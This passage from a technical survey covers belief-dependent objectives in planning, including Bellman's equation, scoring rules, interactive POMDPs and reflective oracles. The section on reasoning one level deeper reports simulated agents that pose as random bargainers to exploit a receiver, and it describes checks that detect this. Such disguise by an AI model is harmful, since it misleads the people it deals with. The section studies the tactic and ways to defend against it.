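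The condition matters because an agent cannot disappoint a partner who expects nothing better than hares. If each agent thinks there is a 10% chance the other will hunt the stag, and thinks the other sees it the same way, $\phi$ is 19.3 and hunting hares together causes no guilt, however large $\theta$ is. Guilt can then help only after expectations rise during training. In experiments with these payoffs and a very large $\theta$ of 200, agents that updated their estimate of what the partner expected cooperated more than guilt-averse agents that did not. The difference was clearest when both started out unlikely to cooperate.

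In a version on a 4 by 4 grid, agents that cared only about their own reward learned to catch hares rather than cooperate, wherever they started. Guilt-averse agents learned to catch the stag, and when they started near the hares, they learned this faster than agents that disliked unequal rewards. But the guilt-averse agents had a good deal of help, because they learned after each episode whether the partner's strategy was cooperative and knew what every outcome was worth to the partner. Without that information, an agent would have to infer the partner's aims from the partner's actions before it could tell whether it had let the partner down.

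## When Bellman's equation survives belief-defined objectives

Bellman's equation works for a robot that wants to be certain where an intruder is, and for an agent that wants an observer to recognise its goal, but it fails for a patient who dreads an appointment she will keep. All three have objectives defined over beliefs, so this feature can't alone cause the failure. The cases differ in how the beliefs change, and especially in whether they depend on the policy the agent is choosing.

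### Adding beliefs to the state

Suppose the reward depends on a belief $b$, which may be the agent's own or an observer's. When the agent takes action $a$ and a signal $o$ arrives, the belief changes by a fixed rule, $b' = U(b,a,o)$. Bayes' rule with a fixed model is one such rule, but $U$ could also describe somebody who overreacts to news. If the agent can keep track of $b$, it can treat the pair $(s,b)$ as the state, and Bellman's equation takes the form already used for observer-aware planning:

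$$V(s,b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(s,b,a,s',b') + \gamma V(s',b')\big]$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and signal, and $U$ then gives the next belief. Knowing earlier events would not improve the prediction of the next pair.
2. The reward depends only on the present pair, the action and the next pair, so the total splits into a reward now and a total from the next pair onwards.
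3. Suppose a policy is optimal at the start, but another policy would do better from some pair that it may reach. Switching to the other policy at that point raises the total and leaves all earlier rewards as they were, so the original policy was not optimal after all.

None of these steps requires $\rho$ to be linear. A curved or discontinuous reward makes the value function harder to store but doesn't change the equation. One of the planners that Thomas and colleagues propose runs an ordinary tree search on exact beliefs, and its convergence guarantee requires only that the reward be bounded.

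If the agent cannot see the state $s$, its own belief about $s$ takes the place of $s$. If it also cannot see what an observer sees, the observer's belief $b$ is hidden too, and the agent needs a belief about the pair $(s,b)$. The observer's mind is part of the agent's environment, so a reward for what she believes is an ordinary reward on an environment state that includes $b$.

Some rewards refer to earlier expectations. Surprise and information gain compare only two successive beliefs, a form of reward that *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) allows, so they need no extra memory. Other rewards reach further back. Suppose a job applicant who is rejected loses $m$, the highest probability of success she has ever believed in. Two applicants both put their chances at 0.5, but one has never been more hopeful and the other was once at 0.85. Each can have a hint that is right 85% of the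 time:

| Highest hope so far | Expected loss without the hint | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.276 |
| 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

If a gift worth 0.01 came with the hint, the second applicant would accept and the first would refuse, although they hold the same belief. Bellman's equation holds again if the state includes $m$, updated by $m' = \max(m,b')$.

Putting the whole history into the state handles any reward that depends on what has happened, but no history occurs twice, so the agent can never reuse a value it has computed. Expanding the state is therefore useful only when a short summary of the past is enough.

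### Replacing certainty with a guess

We can convert some rewards on the agent's own belief into rewards on the original states by using proper scoring rules. A scoring rule pays a forecaster $S(q,s)$ if she reports the distribution $q$ and the true state is $s$. It is proper if reporting her true belief maximises her expected payment.

The logarithmic score, $\ln q(s)$, is proper. If the Tiger agent gives "left" a probability of 0.85 and reports it, its expected score is $0.85\ln 0.85 + 0.15\ln 0.15 = -0.42$. Reporting 0.95 would lower this to −0.49, and reporting 0.5 to −0.69. In general,

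$$\max_q \sum_s b(s)\ln q(s) = \sum_s b(s)\ln b(s) = -H(b)$$

A reward of negative entropy equals the highest expected log score that a reported distribution can achieve under the agent's belief. A designer can therefore replace the reward on beliefs by having the agent report a distribution $q$ at every step and rewarding it with $\ln q(s)$, which depends only on the state $s$ and the agent's action.

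Matthijs Spaan and colleagues proposed this kind of model under the name POMDP-IR, for "information rewards". Each action in it is a pair, made up of a normal action and a guess that affects neither the state nor later observations. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, prove that it is equivalent to a ρ-POMDP whose reward is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Each linear function $\alpha$ becomes a guess that pays $\alpha(s)$ in state $s$, and corresponding policies have the same value at every belief. The guess has no effect on the future, so Bellman's equation separates into two maximisations:

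$$V_t(b) = \max_g \sum_s b(s)R(s,g) \;+\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t-1}(b')\big]$$

With 10 actions and 20 guesses, a solver can therefore consider 30 options instead of 200 pairs.

Entropy is curved, so matching it exactly would need a separate guess for every possible belief. In an example with two states, Satsangi and colleagues use only two guesses, based on the tangents to negative entropy at 0.3 and 0.7. A correct guess gives a reward of −0.35 and a wrong one −1.21, which are roughly $\ln 0.7$ and $\ln 0.3$. The expected reward equals negative entropy at those two beliefs, but it is −0.78 instead of −0.69 at 50/50 and about −0.36 instead of 0 at certainty. It is also linear in the belief from 0.5 to 1, so a signal that cannot change the agent's guess adds nothing to its expected reward at that step.

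The same construction works for other convex rewards. The score for reporting $q$ is the height of the reward's tangent plane at $q$, measured at the point where $s$ is certain. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, and the plane at $b$ touches it at $b$, so an honest report is best and its expected score equals the reward. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) states that every proper scoring rule yields a convex function of the belief, and every convex function yields a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the result for finitely many outcomes to McCarthy in 1956 and to Savage.

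Some of these payments are infinite. The log score is $-\infty$ if the report gave the true state zero probability, and according to *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), Savage excluded it for this reason. A reward of 1 for complete certainty and 0 otherwise is also convex, but payments can reproduce it only if the penalty for a wrong guess is infinite. With a finite penalty, such as 99 for a wrong guess and a reward of 1 for a right one, the agent will guess as soon as it is more than 99% sure.

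Apart from such extreme cases, a convex reward for certainty is an ordinary objective written in another form. Satsangi and colleagues suggest why this form is so common. People usually want information in order to decide something, but in a surveillance task a human operator makes the decision, and the model doesn't include her. The agent's guess takes the place of her choice. A designer who knows what she will ask, such as how many people are in the room, can reward correct answers to that question without using entropy.

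The reduction is more complicated for a team. *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020) considers agents rewarded for the belief that their combined observations support. If two robots have each heard one independent Tiger signal, the pooled belief has an expected entropy of 0.28 nats, while each robot's own belief has an entropy of 0.42 nats. Neither robot can base its guess on the pooled belief.

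### Why a wish for uncertainty is different

With two states, the distance of a belief from 50/50, summed over the states, is $2|p-\tfrac12|$. An agent that chooses between two guesses, one for each state, gets exactly this expected reward if a right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns −1. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) also considers the negative of this distance, for an agent that should stay unsure. No set of guesses can reproduce that reward. The agent would pick the best guess at each belief, so its expected reward would be a maximum of linear functions, which is always convex, whereas this reward has a peak at 50/50.

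Adding other kinds of action doesn't help. By Good's theorem, an agent with rewards on states never loses by receiving free information before it acts. But for the agent that wants to stay unsure, one Tiger signal lowers its reward from 0 to −0.7.

Someone else could make the guess, though. Entropy can also be written as a minimum:

$$H(b) = \min_q \sum_s b(s)\big(-\ln q(s)\big)$$

The agent's uncertainty is the expected penalty of a guesser who knows everything the agent knows and reports as well as possible, so an agent rewarded for its own uncertainty is in effect playing against that guesser. Thomas and colleagues mention tasks in which an agent must keep information from an adversary whose behaviour is known, and note that POMDP-IR cannot represent them. Bellman's equation over beliefs still can, because the adversary's belief changes by a fixed rule.

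### When beliefs depend on the policy

An observer who understands the agent updates her beliefs by applying Bayes' rule with the agent's policy $\pi$, so her update rule $U_\pi$ changes whenever the policy does.

In the earlier junction example, the agent can go left or ahead. An agent heading for goal R always goes ahead, one heading for L goes left with probability $x$, and the observer initially thinks the two goals equally likely. If she sees the agent go ahead, her belief in L becomes $(1-x)/(2-x)$, which is 0.5 if $x=0$, 0.33 if $x=0.5$ and 0 if $x=1$. Going ahead therefore conveys different information depending on how often an agent heading for L goes left. To choose a policy with Bellman's equation, we must already have a value for going ahead, but here that value depends on the policy.

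The same problem can arise without another agent. If the patient predicts herself correctly, her dread depends on her own policy for tomorrow, so step 3 of the proof fails for her.

To compare the ways of handling this, let $J(\pi,\beta)$ be the expected value of following policy $\pi$ when the relevant beliefs are those of someone who expects policy $\beta$. Three different problems are in use:

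- **Commitment:** choose $\pi$ to maximise $J(\pi,\pi)$. The beliefs change along with the policy.
- **Equilibrium:** find a $\pi^*$ that maximises $J(\pi,\pi^*)$ over $\pi$. The agent takes the beliefs as given, and they turn out to be correct.
- **Fixed model:** choose $\pi$ to maximise $J(\pi,\beta_0)$, where $\beta_0$ is an assumption about what the observer expects.

Suppose a warehouse owner inspects her stock on a given night with probability $p$, at a cost of 1 per inspection. An inspection recovers nothing, but staff steal less if they expect one. If they think its probability is $\alpha$, theft costs her $2(1-\alpha)^2$. Her expected cost is therefore $p + 2(1-\alpha)^2$, which gives:

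| Approach | Probability of inspection | Staff's belief | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed model, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fixed model gives the lowest cost, but only while the staff keep believing in inspections that never happen. Once they learn the truth, the cost is 2. Committing to the best policy can never do worse than equilibrium, because every equilibrium policy is among the options. But the owner, like the woman planning a surprise proposal, would need a way to bind herself.

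The right approach depends on what the observers can find out. If they can check the agent's policy, the agent should choose as if under commitment. If they can't, but they reason well or have learned from long experience, equilibrium is the better prediction. Equilibrium also applies to the patient, who knows she cannot bind herself. A fixed model suits brief encounters with people who do not think about the agent's motives, and Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware agents use one.

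Bellman's equation holds unchanged only when the model is fixed, where $(s,b)$ can serve as the state. In an equilibrium, as in psychological games, it can give a player's best policy only when the beliefs are already known and her utility does not depend on her own plans. Under commitment, one generally has to compare whole policies, although planning with public beliefs can restore a recursion when all agents share a goal.

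### Goals that need to succeed only once

One can also start from an agent's behaviour and ask which beliefs and goals would make it optimal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) do this with what they call a teleo-environment. Like any environment, it receives the agent's actions and returns observations, but at each step it also produces a signal of success or no success, which the agent doesn't see. The agent aims to maximise the probability of at least one success. If a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a teleo-environment $\varepsilon$, we may describe the agent as having the beliefs and the goal that $\varepsilon$ represents.

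The probability of success, $S$, satisfies a recursion much like Bellman's equation:

$$S(\pi,\varepsilon) = \Pr(\text{success now}) + \sum_{a,o} \Pr(a,o,\text{no success now})\; S(\pi',\varepsilon')$$

Here $\pi'$ is the rest of the policy $\pi$ after action $a$ and observation $o$, and $\varepsilon'$ is the environment $\varepsilon$ updated on $a$, $o$ and the assumption that success has not occurred. McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), that if $\pi$ is optimal for $\varepsilon$ among all policies, then $\pi'$ is optimal for $\varepsilon'$.

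They call this kind of update value-laden filtering, because the agent behaves as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded, even when it probably has. In their example, the agent succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y. It can't tell which environment it is in, and from then on it needs action A to succeed in X and action B to succeed in Y. Bayes' rule gives X a probability of 0.9, so an agent trying to succeed on the present step would choose A. But an agent in X has already succeeded, and a second success adds nothing. If the right action always works, choosing A leaves the probability of succeeding at least once at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. The value-laden belief gives Y a probability of 1, so the agent chooses B.

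The agent can reach the same choice with an accurate belief. McGregor and colleagues show that one can alter the environment so that success occurs at most once, without changing any policy's probability of success. The agent then updates by ordinary Bayesian reasoning and thinks it is probably in X, where it has nothing left to gain. Both descriptions fit its behaviour, so an observer who saw it choose B could not conclude that it believed it was in Y.

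### The absent-minded driver

The proof again relies on switching to a better policy after a particular history. An agent with limited memory may not be able to do that, because it cannot change its behavior in one situation without changing it in others. The result holds for a restricted set of policies if the set is closed under splicing, meaning that for any two policies in the set, it also contains the policy that follows the first until a particular history occurs and the second from then on.

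The best-known failure is the absent-minded driver problem, introduced by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in 1997. In the version that McGregor and colleagues use, a motorway has endless identical exits and the driver wants to leave at the second. She has no memory, so she must continue with the same probability $c$ at every exit. She succeeds if she continues once and then turns off, which has probability $c(1-c)$. Her best choice is $c = 1/2$, which succeeds a quarter of the time. If she always continues or always turns off, she never succeeds.

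Suppose she has passed the first exit. The updated problem is to turn off at the next exit, and her policy does this with probability 1/2. A memoryless driver who turned off with probability 0.9 would do better from here, but would have succeeded only 9% of the time from the start. The best policy at the start is therefore no longer the best in the updated problem. Splicing would give her a policy that continues at the first exit and turns off at the second, but she would need memory to follow it.

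This driver also has a reason to randomise. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to do so. The failure can also occur when an agent has some memory. McGregor and colleagues construct a task in which an agent with a few memory states has to use one of them for its opening move, but after that move would do better to use them all for something else.

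In the original version, the motorway has only two exits. Turning off at the first pays 0, turning off at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. If the driver continues at each exit with probability $c$, her expected payoff is $4c(1-c) + c^2$, which reaches its maximum of about 1.33 at $c = 2/3$. Suppose she adopts this plan and then finds herself at an exit. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the probability that she is at the first is $1/(1+c) = 0.6$.

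If she now keeps the 0.6 fixed and chooses a new $c$ for the rest of the journey, she maximises

$$0.6\,(4c - 3c^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3c)$$

The maximum is at $c = 1/3$, so changing her plan seems to raise her expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who always followed the new plan would earn only 1.0 per journey. The calculation wrongly keeps the belief from the old policy, when with $c = 1/3$ the probability of being at the first exit is 0.75.

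The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a different way to reason at the exit, which *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) adopts. The driver controls only her present action and takes her behaviour at the other exit as given. With $c = 2/3$ there, turning off now is worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, and continuing is worth $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$. She is indifferent, so she has no reason to abandon her plan. Aumann's approach treats her as two players in equilibrium, and here the equilibrium matches the best plan under commitment.

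*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) points out that choosing the best action at every decision need not produce the best overall plan, even for an agent that always knows how many decisions it has made. Suppose an agent chooses red or blue twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets 3 for choosing red both times, 1 for choosing blue both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose blue at one step, blue is its best choice at the other, so it cannot improve on choosing blue twice by changing only one decision, even though choosing red twice would earn more. Two people who cannot communicate face the same problem, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that any team game can be phrased as the problem of a single agent that forgets.

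## Planning with a model of the other agent's mind

When other agents draw conclusions from an agent's policy, the agent cannot evaluate an action without knowing what they expect. One solution is for each agent to plan alone and treat the others' beliefs and reasoning as uncertain. An observer-aware MDP does this for an observer who only watches and whose reasoning the agent already knows. A more general model also allows the other agent to act, and the planner has to guess how that agent reasons.

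### Interactive POMDPs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) defines the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, in which a planner, Ann, models another agent, Bob. An interactive state pairs a state of the world with a model of Bob, where a model is anything that gives probabilities for his actions. A simple model might make all his actions equally likely. An intentional model gives him a belief, a reward function and the other parts of a POMDP, and predicts that he will act optimally. Ann sees neither the state of the world nor Bob's mind, so she has a belief over the pairs. She can change his beliefs only through something he observes.

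Bob may have beliefs about Ann, including about her beliefs about him, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut this off by giving each agent a level:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the state. It treats the actions of others as noise in the environment, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models of the other agent.
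- A level-$l$ agent has beliefs about the state and about models of the other agent up to level $l-1$.

To plan for Ann at level 2, we first work out what a level-0 Ann would do, then how a level-1 Bob would respond to her, and then Ann's best policy against that Bob.

Suppose Ann knows everything about Bob except his belief $b_B$. After she acts and observes $o_A$, her new belief is

$$b_A'(s',b_B') \propto \sum_{s,\,b_B} b_A(s,b_B) \sum_{a_B} \Pr(a_B\mid b_B)\, T(s,a,s')\, O_A(s',a,o_A) \sum_{o_B} O_B(s',a,o_B)\,\big[b_B' = U_B(b_B,a_B,o_B)\big]$$

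where $a$ stands for both agents' actions and the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For every state and every belief Bob might have, Ann predicts his action and the state that results. She then goes through everything he might observe and performs his update $U_B$ for him. Finally, she gives more weight to the pairs that make her own observation likely.

Bellman's equation then takes its usual form:

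$$V(b_A) = \max_{a_A}\Big[\sum_{s,\,b_B} b_A(s,b_B)\,\mathbb{E}_{a_B}\big[R_A(s,b_B,a)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(b_A')\Big]$$

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow the reward to depend on $b_B$, although they expect that usually only the physical state will matter. The model therefore fits, without any change, the job applicant who wants an employer to think well of her.

They prove that for any finite level, repeated substitution converges to a unique solution at the same rate as in an ordinary POMDP. They also prove that the value is piecewise linear and convex in Ann's belief. This is compatible with the finding of Lepers and colleagues that an agent's value need not be convex in an observer's belief, because the two results are about different beliefs. At the junction, where the reward is the observer's final belief that the agent is heading for L, going left is worth 0.81 if the agent knows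 that the observer's belief starts at 0.5, but 0.5 if the agent thinks it is equally likely to start at 0 or at 1. Convexity in the agent's own belief means only that the agent would never lose by finding out whether the observer's belief starts at 0 or at 1.

Bellman's equation holds here because Bob's update rule is part of Ann's model of him. A level-1 Bob expects Ann to behave like a level-0 agent whatever policy she chooses, so changing her policy does not change how he interprets her actions. Ann plans with a fixed model of her observer, as in an observer-aware MDP, except that she can assign probabilities to many such models.

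### Two agents and one tiger

In the two-agent Tiger problem, Ann and Bob have the same payoffs as in the original. They affect each other only because the tiger moves to a random door whenever either of them opens one. Each also hears whether a door creaks, which reveals with 90% accuracy what the other has just done.

Suppose Ann is at level 1, has no idea where the tiger is, and knows that Bob has none either. She listens, and she can work out that he will listen too, because he knows no more than she does. She then hears the tiger on the left and no creak. Her belief changes in two stages:

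| Tiger | Bob's new belief in "left" | Probability before Ann uses what she heard | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

She now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, as she would if she were alone. But she also has a second-order belief, which assigns probability 0.745 to Bob leaning towards "left".

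The second-order belief helps Ann predict when Bob will open a door. If both listen again, there is a 74.5% chance that Bob's two signals agree. If he opens a door as soon as they do, the tiger will probably move, and what Ann has heard so far will no longer be useful. A planner that treats Bob as constant noise cannot predict this, because it assigns him the same probability of opening a door at every step.

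Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the two planners when Ann knows nothing about Bob's initial belief. Under the noise model, Bob opens each door with probability 0.1 at every step, which is correct for his last step. But in a three-step problem, a level-1 Ann can predict that he will listen with probability 0.966 when two steps remain. Her information is then less likely to become useless, so she can wait longer before acting. At the start, she opens a door only if she is at least 97.1% sure where the tiger is, compared with 95.5% under the noise model. Modelling Bob also raises her expected reward, though she calculates this by assuming that he is a level-0 agent.

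### Planning without an equilibrium

Game theorists usually look for strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other, as in a psychological equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi have two objections to using equilibrium to control an agent. First, a game may have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them. The Bravery Game, for example, has three. Second, an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it thinks the others may not be playing their equilibrium strategies. An I-POMDP gives Ann a best action for every belief she might have, so if Bob does something unexpected, she can revise her model of him and continue.

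The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With $M$ models at each level, planning at level $l$ means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require solving about a thousand. If the nesting never ends, a computer can only approach the solution in the limit.

The results also depend on the number of levels and on what the level-0 agent does. Suppose the woman who sends her partner whichever gift he thinks less likely has a level-0 partner who expects flowers. A level-1 woman sends chocolates, a level-2 partner expects chocolates, and a level-3 woman sends flowers. The prediction keeps switching as levels are added and never reaches the equilibrium, in which each gift has probability 1/2. The modeller therefore has to choose how deeply the partner reasons, much as they would have to choose among equilibria. But an agent in an I-POMDP can treat the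 partner's level as unknown and learn it from his behaviour, as long as it is lower than the agent's own.

### What a message is worth

Ann can also change Bob's belief by telling him something. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, extends the I-POMDP so that agents choose a message $m$ along with each action:

$$V(b_A) = \max_{a_A,\,m}\Big[\mathbb{E}\,R_A(s,a,m) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(b_A')\Big]$$

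A message changes Bob's belief but not the physical state, and Ann's next belief $b_A'$ reflects this change. Here the reward depends only on the physical state, the actions and the penalty for sending the message. Ann therefore values Bob's belief only because it affects his actions, just as the original Tiger agent values its own belief only because it leads to better choices.

The listener treats a message as evidence about the speaker. Bob considers each kind of person Ann might be and asks how likely that person would be to send this message, assuming that speakers tend to say what serves their interests, so he doesn't have to assume that she is honest. The reasoning ends with a level-0 listener, who has no model of the speaker and takes messages literally. If the message gives a distribution $m$, this listener's belief moves from $b$ to $(1-\beta)b + \beta m$, where $\beta$ measures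 trust. Gmytrasiewicz acknowledges that this rule is not Bayesian and suggests that agents could learn $\beta$ from experience.

His example is a cooperative Tiger problem in which each signal is only 60% accurate. Both agents gain 20 if they open the prize door together, lose 50 if they open the tiger's door together, and lose 100 if they open different doors. If Ann is alone and always hears the tiger on the left, she reaches a belief of 0.94 at step 8, after seven signals. If Bob also hears it on the left every time and the two exchange truthful reports of their beliefs, she reaches 0.94 at step 5, after four signals of her own and three of his.

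To use Bob's reports correctly, Ann has to know where his beliefs came from. At step 4 he reports a belief of 0.77, which already includes a signal she told him about. If she treated his report as all new evidence, her own belief would rise to 0.94. Because she keeps track of what he has learned from her, she correctly stops at 0.88. She also needs to predict what he will do. At a belief of 0.94, opening the right-hand door is worth about 16 to her if he opens it too, 2 if he listens, and −100 if he opens the other door.

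This example shows that the update works when each agent knows the other is sincere. It does not test how well a listener copes with a speaker whose interests may oppose hers, and Gmytrasiewicz leaves deception to later work.

### Agents that cannot imagine an equal

A level-$l$ agent considers only agents at lower levels. If two level-1 agents meet, each is wrongly certain that the other is at level 0 or simpler. Two level-5 agents have the same problem. More observations can't correct the error, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

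Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that play in an infinitely repeated game converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player gives some positive probability to the others' actual strategies and plays optimally given her beliefs. Beliefs that meet the first condition are said to contain a "grain of truth".

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which this is easy to arrange. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until step $t$ or until the other defects, then defect forever", including the one that never defects first. The best response to any belief over these strategies is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on. This response is also one of the strategies, so both players' beliefs contain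 a grain of truth. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that the difficulty is quite general. Roughly, if players' beliefs allow them to learn to predict a wide enough range of strategies, their best responses tend to fall outside that range. In matching pennies, for example, Ann wins if she predicts which side of a coin Bob will choose. Suppose she considers every strategy that a computer program could follow. If a program could also make her predictions, one of those strategies would be to run that program and choose the opposite side. To predict all the strategies she considers, Ann would therefore have to make predictions that no program could make, and then she would not be considering opponents like herself.

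### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation may never finish, since each has to simulate the other simulating it. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proposes a hypothetical device, called an oracle, to avoid this. Any program can query the oracle about whether a program $T$ will output 1 on a given input with probability greater than $p$, and $T$ may query the oracle too. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

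The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle on whether $T$ will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. A definite yes makes it output 0 and a definite no makes it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and then a random answer is allowed. The surprise proposal has a similar solution.

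Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy. The class also contains the optimal policies of agents whose beliefs range over the class, so an agent can give positive probability to an opponent exactly as powerful as itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the result for whole environments, which may contain several such agents.

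This answers the objection in principle, but no computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one as closely as desired, though nobody can tell when an approximation is close enough. A grain of truth is also not enough if the agents must learn how the environment works. An optimal Bayesian agent that believes an action might do permanent harm may never try it, and so never discover that it is harmless. Leike and colleagues show that agents converge to an approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

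The problem of multiple equilibria also returns. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to keep left, then keeps to the side the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes to both, they keep left and the answer is correct. If it answers no to both, they keep right and that answer is correct too. It can also answer at random, in which case each keeps left half the time. These three ways of answering correspond to the game's three equilibria, so the oracle the drivers share determines which one they play.

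Later work lets agents predict themselves as well. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes self-prediction central. Its agents are part of the universe they try to predict, so they are uncertain about their own future actions and learn about them the same way they learn about everything else.

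According to Meulemans and colleagues, such agents can reason about others that run similar algorithms and can cooperate in ways that ordinary agents cannot. This could happen as in Broome's twins example, where an agent that does not yet know what it will do can treat its own cooperation as evidence about whether the other will cooperate. The results are for idealised agents, so they describe perfect mutual prediction but not how to achieve it.

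### Reasoning one level deeper

Practical agents reason to a finite depth, and one may reason more deeply than another. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated this difference in a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

The receiver believes that the sender is one of three simple types. One makes random offers, and the other two bargain but insist on keeping at least 0.1 and 0.5 of the unit, respectively. She does well against senders of these types. She rejects the bargainers' offers until they improve, and she accepts anything from the random type, because rejecting an offer would not change its later offers.

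A sender who can simulate the receiver's reasoning has an incentive to seem random, so that the receiver will accept low offers. In the simulations, such senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much they insisted on keeping. The receiver did not become suspicious, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers.

The receiver cannot model someone who reasons more deeply than she does, but she can notice when their behavior fits none of the types she knows. Alon and colleagues therefore give her two checks. One compares the pattern of offers with what each type would typically produce, and the other compares her total earnings with what she should have earned from that type. If no type passes both checks, she rejects every later offer.

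This hurts her too, so it works mainly as a threat. A sender who can simulate her knows she will carry it out, and makes better offers to avoid it. But she would usually do better to accept a low offer, so the threat is credible only because she is bound to her rule, like the warehouse owner who commits to inspections.

In the main simulations, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. With well-chosen settings, they doubled the receiver's earnings per round against the less demanding sender, from a baseline of 0.1. Against the more demanding sender, the receiver beat that baseline only with the most lenient settings. With stricter settings, bargaining broke down and both agents lost.

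The checks can also wrongly flag a sender who really is random. Even the most lenient settings reduced the receiver's average earnings from such a sender from 0.5 to about 0.4, and with strict settings she almost always rejected him by mistake. No setting was best against every sender. Alon and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently well-disguised opponent could pass both checks. The checks therefore reduce the advantage of deeper reasoning but don't remove it, and how much the receiver loses by using them depends on how often she meets harmless senders who behave unpredictably.

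### Correcting what a teacher thinks the learner knows

Modelling another person's beliefs can also help that person. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) asked people to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The teacher places one card at a time and the learner comments on what it has understood. Teachers tend to choose cards that resemble the rule they have in mind and neglect cards that would eliminate alternatives, so they may think the learner knows more than it does.

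The learner maintains a second-order belief, an estimate of what the teacher thinks the learner believes. When this estimate differs enough from the learner's actual belief, the learner tells the teacher what she seems to be trying to teach and which alternative it still considers possible. Callaghan and colleagues use the I-POMDP only to track these beliefs and do not solve it, so the experiment tests the model of the teacher's mind but not long-term planning.

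They recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, each of whom taught three learners. Two of the learners had no model of the teacher and could only comment on their own uncertainty. To keep the amount of feedback similar, these two sometimes made two comments at once. One made double comments whenever the second-order model would have produced a comment, and the other made them at random times.

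The main measure was how informative each card was compared with the best card available. After feedback with two statements, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others ($p$ about 0.003 in both comparisons). They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. The timing of the feedback also seems to matter. After single comments, which had the same form for all three learners, people chose better cards for the two learners that used the second-order model's timing than for the one with random timing.

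The evidence that teaching became faster is weaker. People placed fewer cards with the second-order learner than with the learner that copied its timing ($p$ about 0.04), but the overall difference among the three learners was not significant at the 5% level. Session length and people's confidence that the learner understood did not differ significantly. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of modeling people's beliefs from the effect of what the learner said. Only the second-order learner told people what they seemed to be teaching, and a simpler program that made such remarks without tracking anyone's beliefs might have produced part of the benefit.

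## Planning from what all agents know in common

An agent in an interactive POMDP plans alone, using its own guesses about how the others reason. Agents who can agree on a plan in advance can instead start from what all of them know and treat whatever only some of them know as uncertain. The state in Bellman's equation is then the public belief, which is the distribution over environment states and private information that anyone could compute from the common information.

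### The coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, study teams whose members make private observations and share some of what they have seen and done, for instance after a delay or at regular intervals. They imagine a coordinator who knows only what the members have shared. She gives each member a prescription, a rule that maps the member's private information to an action, because the best action may depend on something she hasn't seen.

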